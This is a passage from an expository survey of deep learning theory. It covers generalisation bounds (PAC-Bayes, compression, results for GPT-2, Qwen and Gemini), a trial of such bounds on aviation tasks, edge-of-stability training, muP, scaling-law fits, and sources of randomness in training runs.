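1. Fresh noise is nearly at right angles to this trace, so it does little harm and the classifier gets new examples right.
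2. Take the training set and reverse the sign of all the noise, keeping the labels. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the reversed set is as typical a sample as the original.
3. The reversed noise points directly against the trace and outweighs the useful coordinates. The classifier gets essentially every example in the reversed set wrong.
4. So for a typical dataset, there is a model that training could have produced from another sample whose error on this dataset is near 100%, although its true error is near zero. A bound that covers all these models at once has to permit a gap of almost 1.

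Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network that learned to tell which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point was on. They also found that several published bounds based on the size of the weights grew as the training set grew, while the test error fell.

Their proof concerns specially constructed data, so it does not show that uniform convergence fails for every practical network. It also does not rule out bounds for a randomised or simplified version of a network, and most of the successful bounds so far have been of this kind.

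For a few learning problems, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that a learning algorithm exists. *Learnability can be undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019) describes one such problem. The result depends on having a continuum of possible inputs and on allowing learners to be arbitrary mathematical functions, whereas a computer with finite precision has only finitely many possible inputs.

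### PAC-Bayes and compression

The count above charges every network the same price. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charges less for networks that the developer considered likely in advance. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior distribution P over models. Training then produces another distribution, Q, and the system draws a model from Q when it makes a prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version, which for error rates reads

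E[L(h)] ≤ E[L̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Here h is a model drawn from Q, and E is the average over such draws. L(h) is the model's true error, and L̂(h) is its error on the n training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves Q equal to P and grows as Q concentrates on models that are unlikely under P.

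With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound on the gap is 1 percentage point when the divergence is 0, 10 points when it is 1,000, and 22 points when it is 5,000. The bound holds even if the prior is a poor guess, though it will then be loose.

Compression bounds grow with the length of a model's description. Before training, the developer fixes a code in which no description is the beginning of another, and gives each model with a b-bit description a prior probability of 2⁻ᵇ. If training returns a single model, the divergence in the formula is b ln 2. Writing out the million 32-bit parameters in full again gives a divergence of 22.2 million and a gap near 15. For a gap of 10 points with 50,000 examples, the whole description can be only about 1,430 bits long, or roughly 180 characters of plain text.

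Developers have two ways to come near that. They can restrict training to a few directions in the space of parameters and round the results coarsely. They can also start from a pretrained network and describe only the changes. The pretrained network adds nothing to the length of the description if they fixed it before drawing the data.

### The first non-vacuous bounds

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) applies the PAC-Bayes method to a network with about 471,000 parameters, trained on 55,000 images to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random starting weights, trained the network, and then searched for a distribution around the trained weights that minimised the bound. The bound covers a network that redraws its weights at random from this distribution. It limited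 that network's error to at most 16.1%, and the test error was 3.4%. For a network trained on random labels, the same method gave a value above 1, so this bound distinguishes real labels from random ones, which the older bounds could not do. The guarantee does not extend to the original network, which had a test error of 1.8%.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) used compression to bound the error of a language model. They trained a model with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters, but restricted training to a small subspace of the parameters. Their bound on the loss was 12.1 bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. For the share of tokens where the model's top choice is wrong, the bound was about 96%. This shows that the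 model does better than pure guessing, which is wrong more than 99.99% of the time, but the bound is too weak to justify deploying a system.

Later that year, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They did this by counting individual tokens, rather than whole documents, as data. As a result, the bounds apply only to new next tokens in contexts from the training text, not to new documents.

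### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

A prompt takes far less information to specify than a network does. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, left Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash unchanged and searched for a prompt that made it recognise hate speech in online comments. They gave each prompt a penalty, which was larger the less probable the prompt was under a language model given a short description of the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a penalty of 17.4 and, with 160 labelled comments, an error bound of 46.8%. A long prompt tuned only for accuracy had a penalty of 83.3 and, with the same number of comments, a bound of 95%. The 46.8% bound is barely better than the 50% error rate of tossing a coin, but it applies to the model and prompt that a developer would deploy.

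Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a common way of training language models to reason, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They took Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a "teacher" on the rewards, using a method with many adjustable parameters.
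2. They trained a "student" to imitate it, starting from the same base model but with very few adjustable parameters.
3. They rounded those parameters to five possible values.

The penalty in the bound depends only on the student's changes to the base model. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 6 to 11 points below the student's actual accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. These are by far the most informative bounds yet for a language model of this size. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy a somewhat weaker model. Zhu and colleagues also tried the usual fine-tuning method, without this extreme compression, and got vacuous bounds.

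Both results hold only if the starting model did not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. This is difficult to check because the datasets are public, and the developers of Gemini and Qwen may have trained the models on them.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, tried to base the penalty on what a network uses internally instead of on its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and set the penalty by the number of features in use. For 70,000 held-out text sequences, the bounds were 14.8 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.6 for Google's Gemma-2B, against 15.6 and 18.0 for guessing uniformly over all tokens. The bounds apply to models with their original weights but altered predictions,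 in which half of the probability is spread evenly over all tokens.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the frozen model's loss on the same sequences, would give a tighter bound. For GPT-2, their feature count adds about 7 bits, while Hoeffding's inequality would add less than 0.1. Their bound may help explain why language models generalise, but a certifier with those 70,000 sequences has no reason to use it.

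Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of an unmodified network by training a second, simpler model (the surrogate) that has a good error bound. They run both models on unlabelled inputs that neither has seen and count how often the answers differ, which lets them bound the rate of disagreement. The original network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of the two bounds.

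For ResNet18, which had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, surrogates based on compression and PAC-Bayes gave bounds of 35.1% and 28.1% respectively. The tightest bound, 17.4%, came from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. An older bound based on the size of the weights was about 4 × 10²¹ percent for the same network. If the developer has enough fresh labelled images, testing ResNet18 directly is simpler and gives a tighter bound, so surrogates are most useful where unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

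It could also help when a developer compresses a model that has already passed its tests. Bazinet and colleagues put an upper bound of about 2% on the performance two language models lost when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. They did not need a useful bound for the original or the rounded model on its own.

| Work | Model and quantity | Bound | For comparison | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
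| Dziugaite and Roy | Small network, error on digits | 16.1% | Test error 3.4% | A randomised version |
| Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues | GPT-2 design, bits per token | 12.1 | Guessing 15.6 | A model trained to be compressible |
| Madras and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, error on hate speech | 46.8% | Test error 11.2% | The deployed model and prompt |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy in four domains | 6–11 points below measured accuracy | Base model 9–51 points below the bound | The compressed student |
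| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Gemma-2B, bits per token | 13.6 | Measured loss 6.4 | Original weights, altered predictions |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet18, error on CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | Test error 5.8% | The unmodified network |

### Trying the bounds on aviation tasks

Most of these experiments used research benchmarks. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) calculates several published bounds for three aviation tasks. It is the final report of MLEAP, a project carried out for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) by a consortium that included Airbus Protect. The tasks were telling drones how to turn to avoid a collision (the ACAS Xu system), finding dents in photographs of aircraft, and transcribing the speech of air traffic controllers. The table shows the values for a PAC-Bayes bound close to the formula above. Any value over 1 is vacuous.

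| Task | Parameters | Bound before training | Bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Finding dents | 7 million | 28,372 | 15 |
| Transcribing speech | 310 million | About 1 million | 90 |

The figures for the two large networks are rough because the consortium had to approximate their designs with simpler ones. But the other bounds it calculated for them were also vacuous, both before and after training. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones.

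The collision-avoidance network's good result comes mainly from the amount of data. It had over 13 million training examples, a thousand for each parameter, so even the crude count of 32-bit parameters gives a gap of about 0.1. Few tasks have that much data per parameter. The examples came from an existing table of instructions that the network was meant to replace, so a developer could compare the network's answer with every entry and wouldn't need the bound for those entries. The bound also assumes that examples are i.i.d., which doesn't describe how drones meet in the air.

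A small gap did not guarantee the right instruction either. The network predicts a cost for each possible instruction, and the system picks the one with the lowest cost. The consortium warns that two costs may differ by as little as 1%, so a small prediction error can change the instruction. In one simulation, the network recommended a sharp turn when the other aircraft was still far away, while the table called for a slight turn.

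### Single inputs, rare failures and shifted data

Suppose a developer does obtain an error bound of 3% for the exact network in a product that reads medical scans. Like the papaya bound, it limits only the average error, so a network that misreads every scan from a group making up 3% of patients could satisfy it.

Guaranteeing a very low failure rate this way takes an impractical number of examples. For a model with no errors on n independent training examples and a description of b bits, a sharper version of the compression bound limits the error to (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Even with a description of only 1,000 bits, the developer needs about 700 million examples to guarantee at most one error in a million with 99% confidence. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the description.

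The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, for example if the hospital buys a new scanner. Zhu and colleagues note that their bounds fail under distribution shift unless the developer has labelled examples from the new domain. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, the developer can use them to estimate the error on the new scans directly, without a penalty for description length.

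## Forecasting a large training run from theory and smaller runs

The tightest error bounds for deep networks apply to models that already exist. Before a large training run, the developer has to choose the step size, network size and amount of data, and wants to know what loss these choices will produce. Before collecting any data, a developer using logistic regression with a ridge penalty can calculate from a theorem how many steps will be enough. Developers of deep networks rely on the mathematics of simplified networks and on curves fitted to smaller runs.

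### Why the convex theorems do not carry over

The convex theory does not apply even to a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. For an input of 1 whose correct output is also 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. On a convex surface, the loss there could not be above zero. Gradient descent that starts exactly at (0, 0) never moves, because the slope there is zero. From almost any point nearby it reaches a solution, and the starting point determines which one.

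The solutions also differ in how sharply the loss curves around them. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the greatest curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature a, the loss is roughly ½ax², where x is the distance from the bottom, so a gradient step of size η changes x to (1 − ηa)x. The distance shrinks if a is below 2/η and grows if a is above it, because each step then overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a curvature of 19 the distance shrinks by 10% per step, and at 21 it grows by 10%, or more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. Gradient descent with this step size can therefore settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

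For a network with many parameters, we compare 2/η with the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). The usual convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of many networks during full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from all the training examples. In practice, the sharpness tended to rise to 2/η and then hover at or just above it. In one run with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth more and more widely. About 215 steps later the loss jumped. Training on a quadratic loss would have diverged, but here the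 loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed near 200. The same thing happened in convolutional networks for images and in a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A developer could restore the assumption by taking tiny steps, but training would take many more of them. For VGG, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness would climb from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the step size would have to be below 0.0009 and training would need at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

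Training does not diverge, because the curvature changes as the weights move. Simon and colleagues describe a mechanism in which wide oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness until the oscillations die down. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a simple function constructed to show the effect, training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. For ordinary networks, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and Damian, 2024) averages out the oscillations and derives a differential equation for the smoothed path. The equation's predictions closely match long training runs. Nobody yet has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

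A large limitation of these results, as Cohen and colleagues point out, is that almost nobody trains neural networks with full-batch gradient descent. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and the sharpness then does not necessarily settle at a value one could calculate from the settings.

### Networks simple enough to solve

A deep linear network stacks layers of weights like the two-weight example, without the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks have between layers. Suppose the correct product of the two weights is s, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − s)², and both weights start at the same small positive value. For very small steps, the product a = w₁w₂ follows

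da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The solution is an S-shaped curve: a stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. If a starts at 0.001, it gets halfway at t ≈ 3.5 when s is 1, and at t ≈ 23 when s is 0.1. According to Simon and colleagues, Saxe and others showed in 2014 that larger linear networks split into independent components that each follow such a curve, provided the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights suit the task. The network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often learn simpler functions first too. But a linear network can compute only weighted sums. For the three papayas whose sugar content rises and then falls with firmness, it could do no better than the flat line from least squares.

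The neural tangent kernel (NTK) comes from a simplification that keeps the nonlinear functions. It replaces the network f with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side can be a complicated function of the input x, but it is linear in the weights θ, so the squared loss is convex again. Training becomes a form of ridge regression with the kernel K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), under which two inputs are similar if the same changes to the weights would affect both outputs. With the conventional scaling of the starting weights, the approximation becomes exact as the layers grow infinitely wide, because each weight then needs to change very little. Theorists can calculate the whole course of training and accurately predict the test error.

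In the linear approximation, the hidden layers keep the random features they started with, whereas a real network adapts its features to the data. As a result, the theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs. It may suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch, since there is some evidence that language models stay close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning.

### Tuning a small network to set up a large one

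Whether a very wide network learns features depends on how its settings change with its width. Theorists write each setting as a constant times a power of the width, for example η = η₀ · widthᶜ for the step size, and look for exponents that keep training useful as the width grows without limit. Simon and colleagues report that every choice of exponents for which training neither blows up nor stalls leads either to the frozen features of the NTK or to features that change during training. The Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, is the choice that keeps features changing. It scales the last layer down in proportion to the width instead of its square root, so the other weights must move further. Under μP, c is −1 for hidden layers trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, so a network 32 times as wide uses 1/32 of the step size in those layers.

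Under μP, the best η₀ hardly depends on the width once the networks are wide enough. In an experiment with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate (step size) fell with width under the standard scheme but stayed nearly constant under μP. A developer can therefore try many learning rates on a cheap, narrow network and use the best one for a wide network that is too expensive to train twice.

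The supporting theory is about infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at the widths people use. μP also does not predict the loss that the large network will reach.

### Scaling laws for the loss

For that, developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

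L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss on new text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens. The constant E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite network and finite data.

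In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues read 240 of the original data points off a published chart and refitted the same formula. Their constants differ noticeably from the originals. The last two columns give the predicted loss for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built based on its results, and for a much larger model.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
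|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.921 | 1.795 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.974 | 1.878 |

For Chinchilla, the original fit gives a network penalty of 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 ≈ 0.085 and a data penalty of 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 ≈ 0.142. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.921. With the new constants, the penalties are 0.082 and 0.075, and the predicted loss is 1.974. The two predictions differ by only 0.05, but the original fit implies that more data could remove nearly twice as much of the loss.

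The gap between the two forecasts grows to 0.08 for the bigger model in the table, which takes about 200 times as much computation. The original forecast of 1.795 is below the new fit's floor of 1.817, which no amount of computation could get under. But the floor has a standard error of 0.03, so we can't tell from the data which forecast is more accurate.

The fits also imply different ways to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and for a fixed total the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With the new constants, both sides are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its design was close to ideal. With the original constants, they are 0.029 and 0.041, so a smaller network with more data would have done better. The optimum under the original fit is about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20, which is consistent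 with two other methods in the same paper.

This happened because the original team's fitting program averaged the errors when it should have summed them, so it stopped too early. The paper also printed rounded constants, which made the predictions worse. It gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying such a narrow interval would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

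An earlier disagreement about the best network size had larger consequences. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan concluded that the best size grows as the 0.73 power of computation, while Hoffmann's team put the power at 0.50. If computation increases a hundredfold, the best network is 29 times as large by the first estimate and 10 times as large by the second. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the discrepancy to the 2020 study's use of small-scale experiments and its failure to count some of the parameters.

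Outsiders often cannot check such fits. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to reproduce their results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted runs and the target grows. Even a perfect formula would leave some error, because a different random start can change the loss by up to 4%, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. At Chinchilla's loss, that is about 0.08, more than the difference between the two fits. The same paper found that adding measurements from partway through each run greatly improves the fit, so a developer can get better forecasts without more runs.

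### From loss to skill

A buyer wants to know whether a model can do a task, and this is harder to forecast than the loss. Suppose an answer consists of 50 tokens that all have to be right, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. At 90% per token, it gets 0.5% of the answers right. At 95% it gets 8% right, and at 99% it gets 61% right. Someone who had tested only the weakest model might conclude that stronger models would fail too. The loss also averages over all kinds of text, so it may not show progress or failure on the small part that a task depends on.

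Measurements of skill are noisier too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different data, so they used benchmark scores instead, and they had to repeat runs with several seeds to get clearer results. They estimate that better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. A scaling law fitted to one year's data and recipe would therefore have become outdated within a few years.

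Developers train language models further after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, can add skills that the pretraining loss does not reflect. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

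Ivanov (November 2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index still rose over time, 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this estimate is right, a perfect forecast of the pretraining loss would miss around half of the progress in skill. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also applies to the leading closed models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers the loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

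### When the method changes

A fitted curve describes only the family of methods it was fitted to. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to language models that generate text by diffusion, filling in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models. But for a given compute budget, the best network was smaller than Chinchilla's rule prescribes and needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data.

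Trends over time are even more fragile, because they mix changes in method with changes in scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, as a common measure of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The 13 losses were measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Over the nine months to November, that amounts to a drop of 0.12, which would have taken more than five years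 at the old rate.

Outsiders disagree about what happened. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. If so, a formula in N and D might have predicted the new losses well, and only the assumption of steady progress over time was wrong. Others doubt the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports concerns that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens, and that the bend in the curve is an artefact, although the post describes this as unlikely. To decide between these explanations, outsiders would need to know each network's size and how much data and computation it used.

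Loss and capability have twice changed trend separately, so predicting either from the other would have given wrong forecasts. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR found no break in two capability indices to match the one in loss, and hypothesized that models differ in how well they use longer answers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the best capability scores began to rise about twice as fast that year, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in that period.

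*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki concedes in his own post. One is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, which is the constant E in the scaling law. Two fits to largely the same data gave values of E that differed by 0.12.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

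Simon and colleagues believe that these partial results will grow into a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict quantities such as loss and sharpness without following each weight, much as a theory of gases predicts pressure and temperature without following each molecule. Its forecasts would describe the typical case, not the worst case.

Much of the programme depends on the discretization hypothesis, the idea that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid. Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. Its proponents say that a benefit of finite size would refute it if no infinite network could match that benefit by other means.

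Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of effort have produced no such theory. They reply that researchers have only recently had large networks to experiment on, and that other sciences also took decades. Another objection is that language models are too complicated. They answer that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole, and μP is good evidence for this. Critics also say that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to describe a model's behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues accept that researchers will have to study behaviour separately, just as psychologists do not work from physics. Some critics would rather have a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs one as well.

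The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. The paper's most durable answer is that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow themselves, even if AI discovers it.

The argument makes a good case that these results are useful, since developers already rely on scaling laws and μP, but a weaker case that the separate results will combine into one theory. An obvious test is to calculate the exponents α and β from the data and the network design before anyone trains a model, which no existing theory can do reliably. Simon and colleagues list this among ten problems they expect the field to solve within a decade.

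### What a successful theory would leave open

Even if the theory predicted the loss of every training run to within 0.01, a certifier would still learn very little about rare failures. Suppose a model should be nearly certain of the correct token, which might be the dose in a prescription, but gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000. The loss on that token is about 10. If this happens once in a million tokens, it raises the average loss by 0.00001, a thousandth of the forecast's margin of error.

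The forecast is also only an average over the models that a training recipe produces. Once the developer has a frozen model to certify, they can measure its loss directly. Neither the forecast nor the measured loss covers inputs from a different source.

A forecast can still help show whether training went as planned. If the developer records the forecast before the run and the final loss is much higher than predicted, the data or the code may have a fault, and the certifier can ask for an explanation before any further tests.

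## Finding and controlling randomness in training and in use

Training a model twice with the same recipe usually gives two different models, even when training goes as forecast. A language model may also answer the same question differently from one hour to the next. Engineers can remove much of this variation once they know where it comes from.

### Five sources, in the order to check them

1. Initial weights. A pseudo-random number generator produces them, so fixing its seed fixes the weights. This costs nothing.
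2. Data order. Training programs shuffle the examples before each pass through the data. A seed fixes the order, again for free, although a developer who resumes an interrupted run must also have saved the generator's state.
3. Dropout and data augmentation. Augmentation makes random changes to training images, such as flipping or cropping them. Seeds fix both. Switching augmentation off would also remove the randomness, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell from about 94% to 87.5% in an experiment by Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*.
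4. Parallel hardware. No seed controls the order in which processors finish their work. The developer has to switch to routines that always add numbers in the same order. For cuDNN, a widely used library of such routines, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, put the loss of speed at about 15%.
5. Sampling of outputs. Setting a parameter called the temperature to zero makes a chatbot take the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random, at the price of variety. Some serving software offers a seed for each request instead, which keeps the variety and repeats the draw, as SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains.

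Engineers sometimes fix only the random seeds, which may not be enough to make training repeatable. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports that a program learning to play Go took a widely varying number of training passes to reach its target even when the seed stayed the same.

### Why the order of addition matters

Rounding can change even a sum of three numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

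(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the upper line, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and the error remains after the next addition. In the lower line, 0.2 + 0.3 gives exactly 0.5. The error is larger when the numbers differ greatly in size. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1.

A training step adds up contributions from many examples, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among its cores. If each core adds its share to the total as soon as it is ready, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, locates the problem mainly in the backward pass, the part of training that computes the gradients. DeepSeek's engineers gave each core its own storage and then added the partial sums in a fixed order. They wanted repeatable training mostly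 for debugging, so that they could replay a sudden jump in the loss and look for its cause.

### How one bit grows into a different model

The effect of an error in the sixteenth decimal place depends on whether training damps or amplifies it. Summers and Dinneen tested this on a 14-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10. They trained it once with every source of randomness fixed, then changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and trained it again. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 after three. Training ended with two different networks, both near 90% accuracy.

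Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.22 when only the hardware's rounding varied, and 0.21 when the only change was one bit in one weight. Two networks from any of these groups disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images. Even runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the training data ended up nearly as far apart. So controlling four of the five sources barely reduces the variation, because the fifth can cause all of it by itself.

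Not all studies find that the sources of randomness have equal effects. Apicella and colleagues often found that the starting weights caused the most disagreement, and Jordan found that the one-bit result depends on how long training lasts.

Each step multiplies the gap between two runs by roughly 1 − ηa, the factor from the previous section, where η is the step size and a is the curvature. Where the loss curves downwards, a is negative, so the gap grows. If it grew by 10% per step, a gap of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ would reach 1 in about 225 steps, or little more than two passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 512. When Summers and Dinneen trained linear models, a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions, as the convex theory predicts. The instability returned when they added one hidden layer.

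Training can be just as sensitive to its settings. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a tiny network with 272 weights many times, each time with a slightly different pair of learning rates for its two layers. He coloured each pair blue if training converged and red if it diverged. The border between the colours kept showing new detail as he magnified it by a factor of more than ten billion, until he reached the limits of 64-bit arithmetic. Near such a border, the fact that one setting works does not guarantee that nearby settings will.

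The maps cover only regions that Sohl-Dickstein picked by hand, and he saw fractal structure only at the border. He notes that some stretches of the border must be smooth, for instance where only the last layer trains and the problem reduces to linear regression. Still, the best settings typically lie close to the border. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss made the border fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports fractal-like borders for transformers of the kind used in language models.

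### How much the finished models differ

Differences between training runs often don't show up in the final test scores. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Random guessing would give 50%.

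The worst models seem to have learned that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. That shortcut works well on the standard data, so neither the training loss nor the standard test penalises it much. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found that models with the shortcut and models without it lie in separate valleys of the loss.

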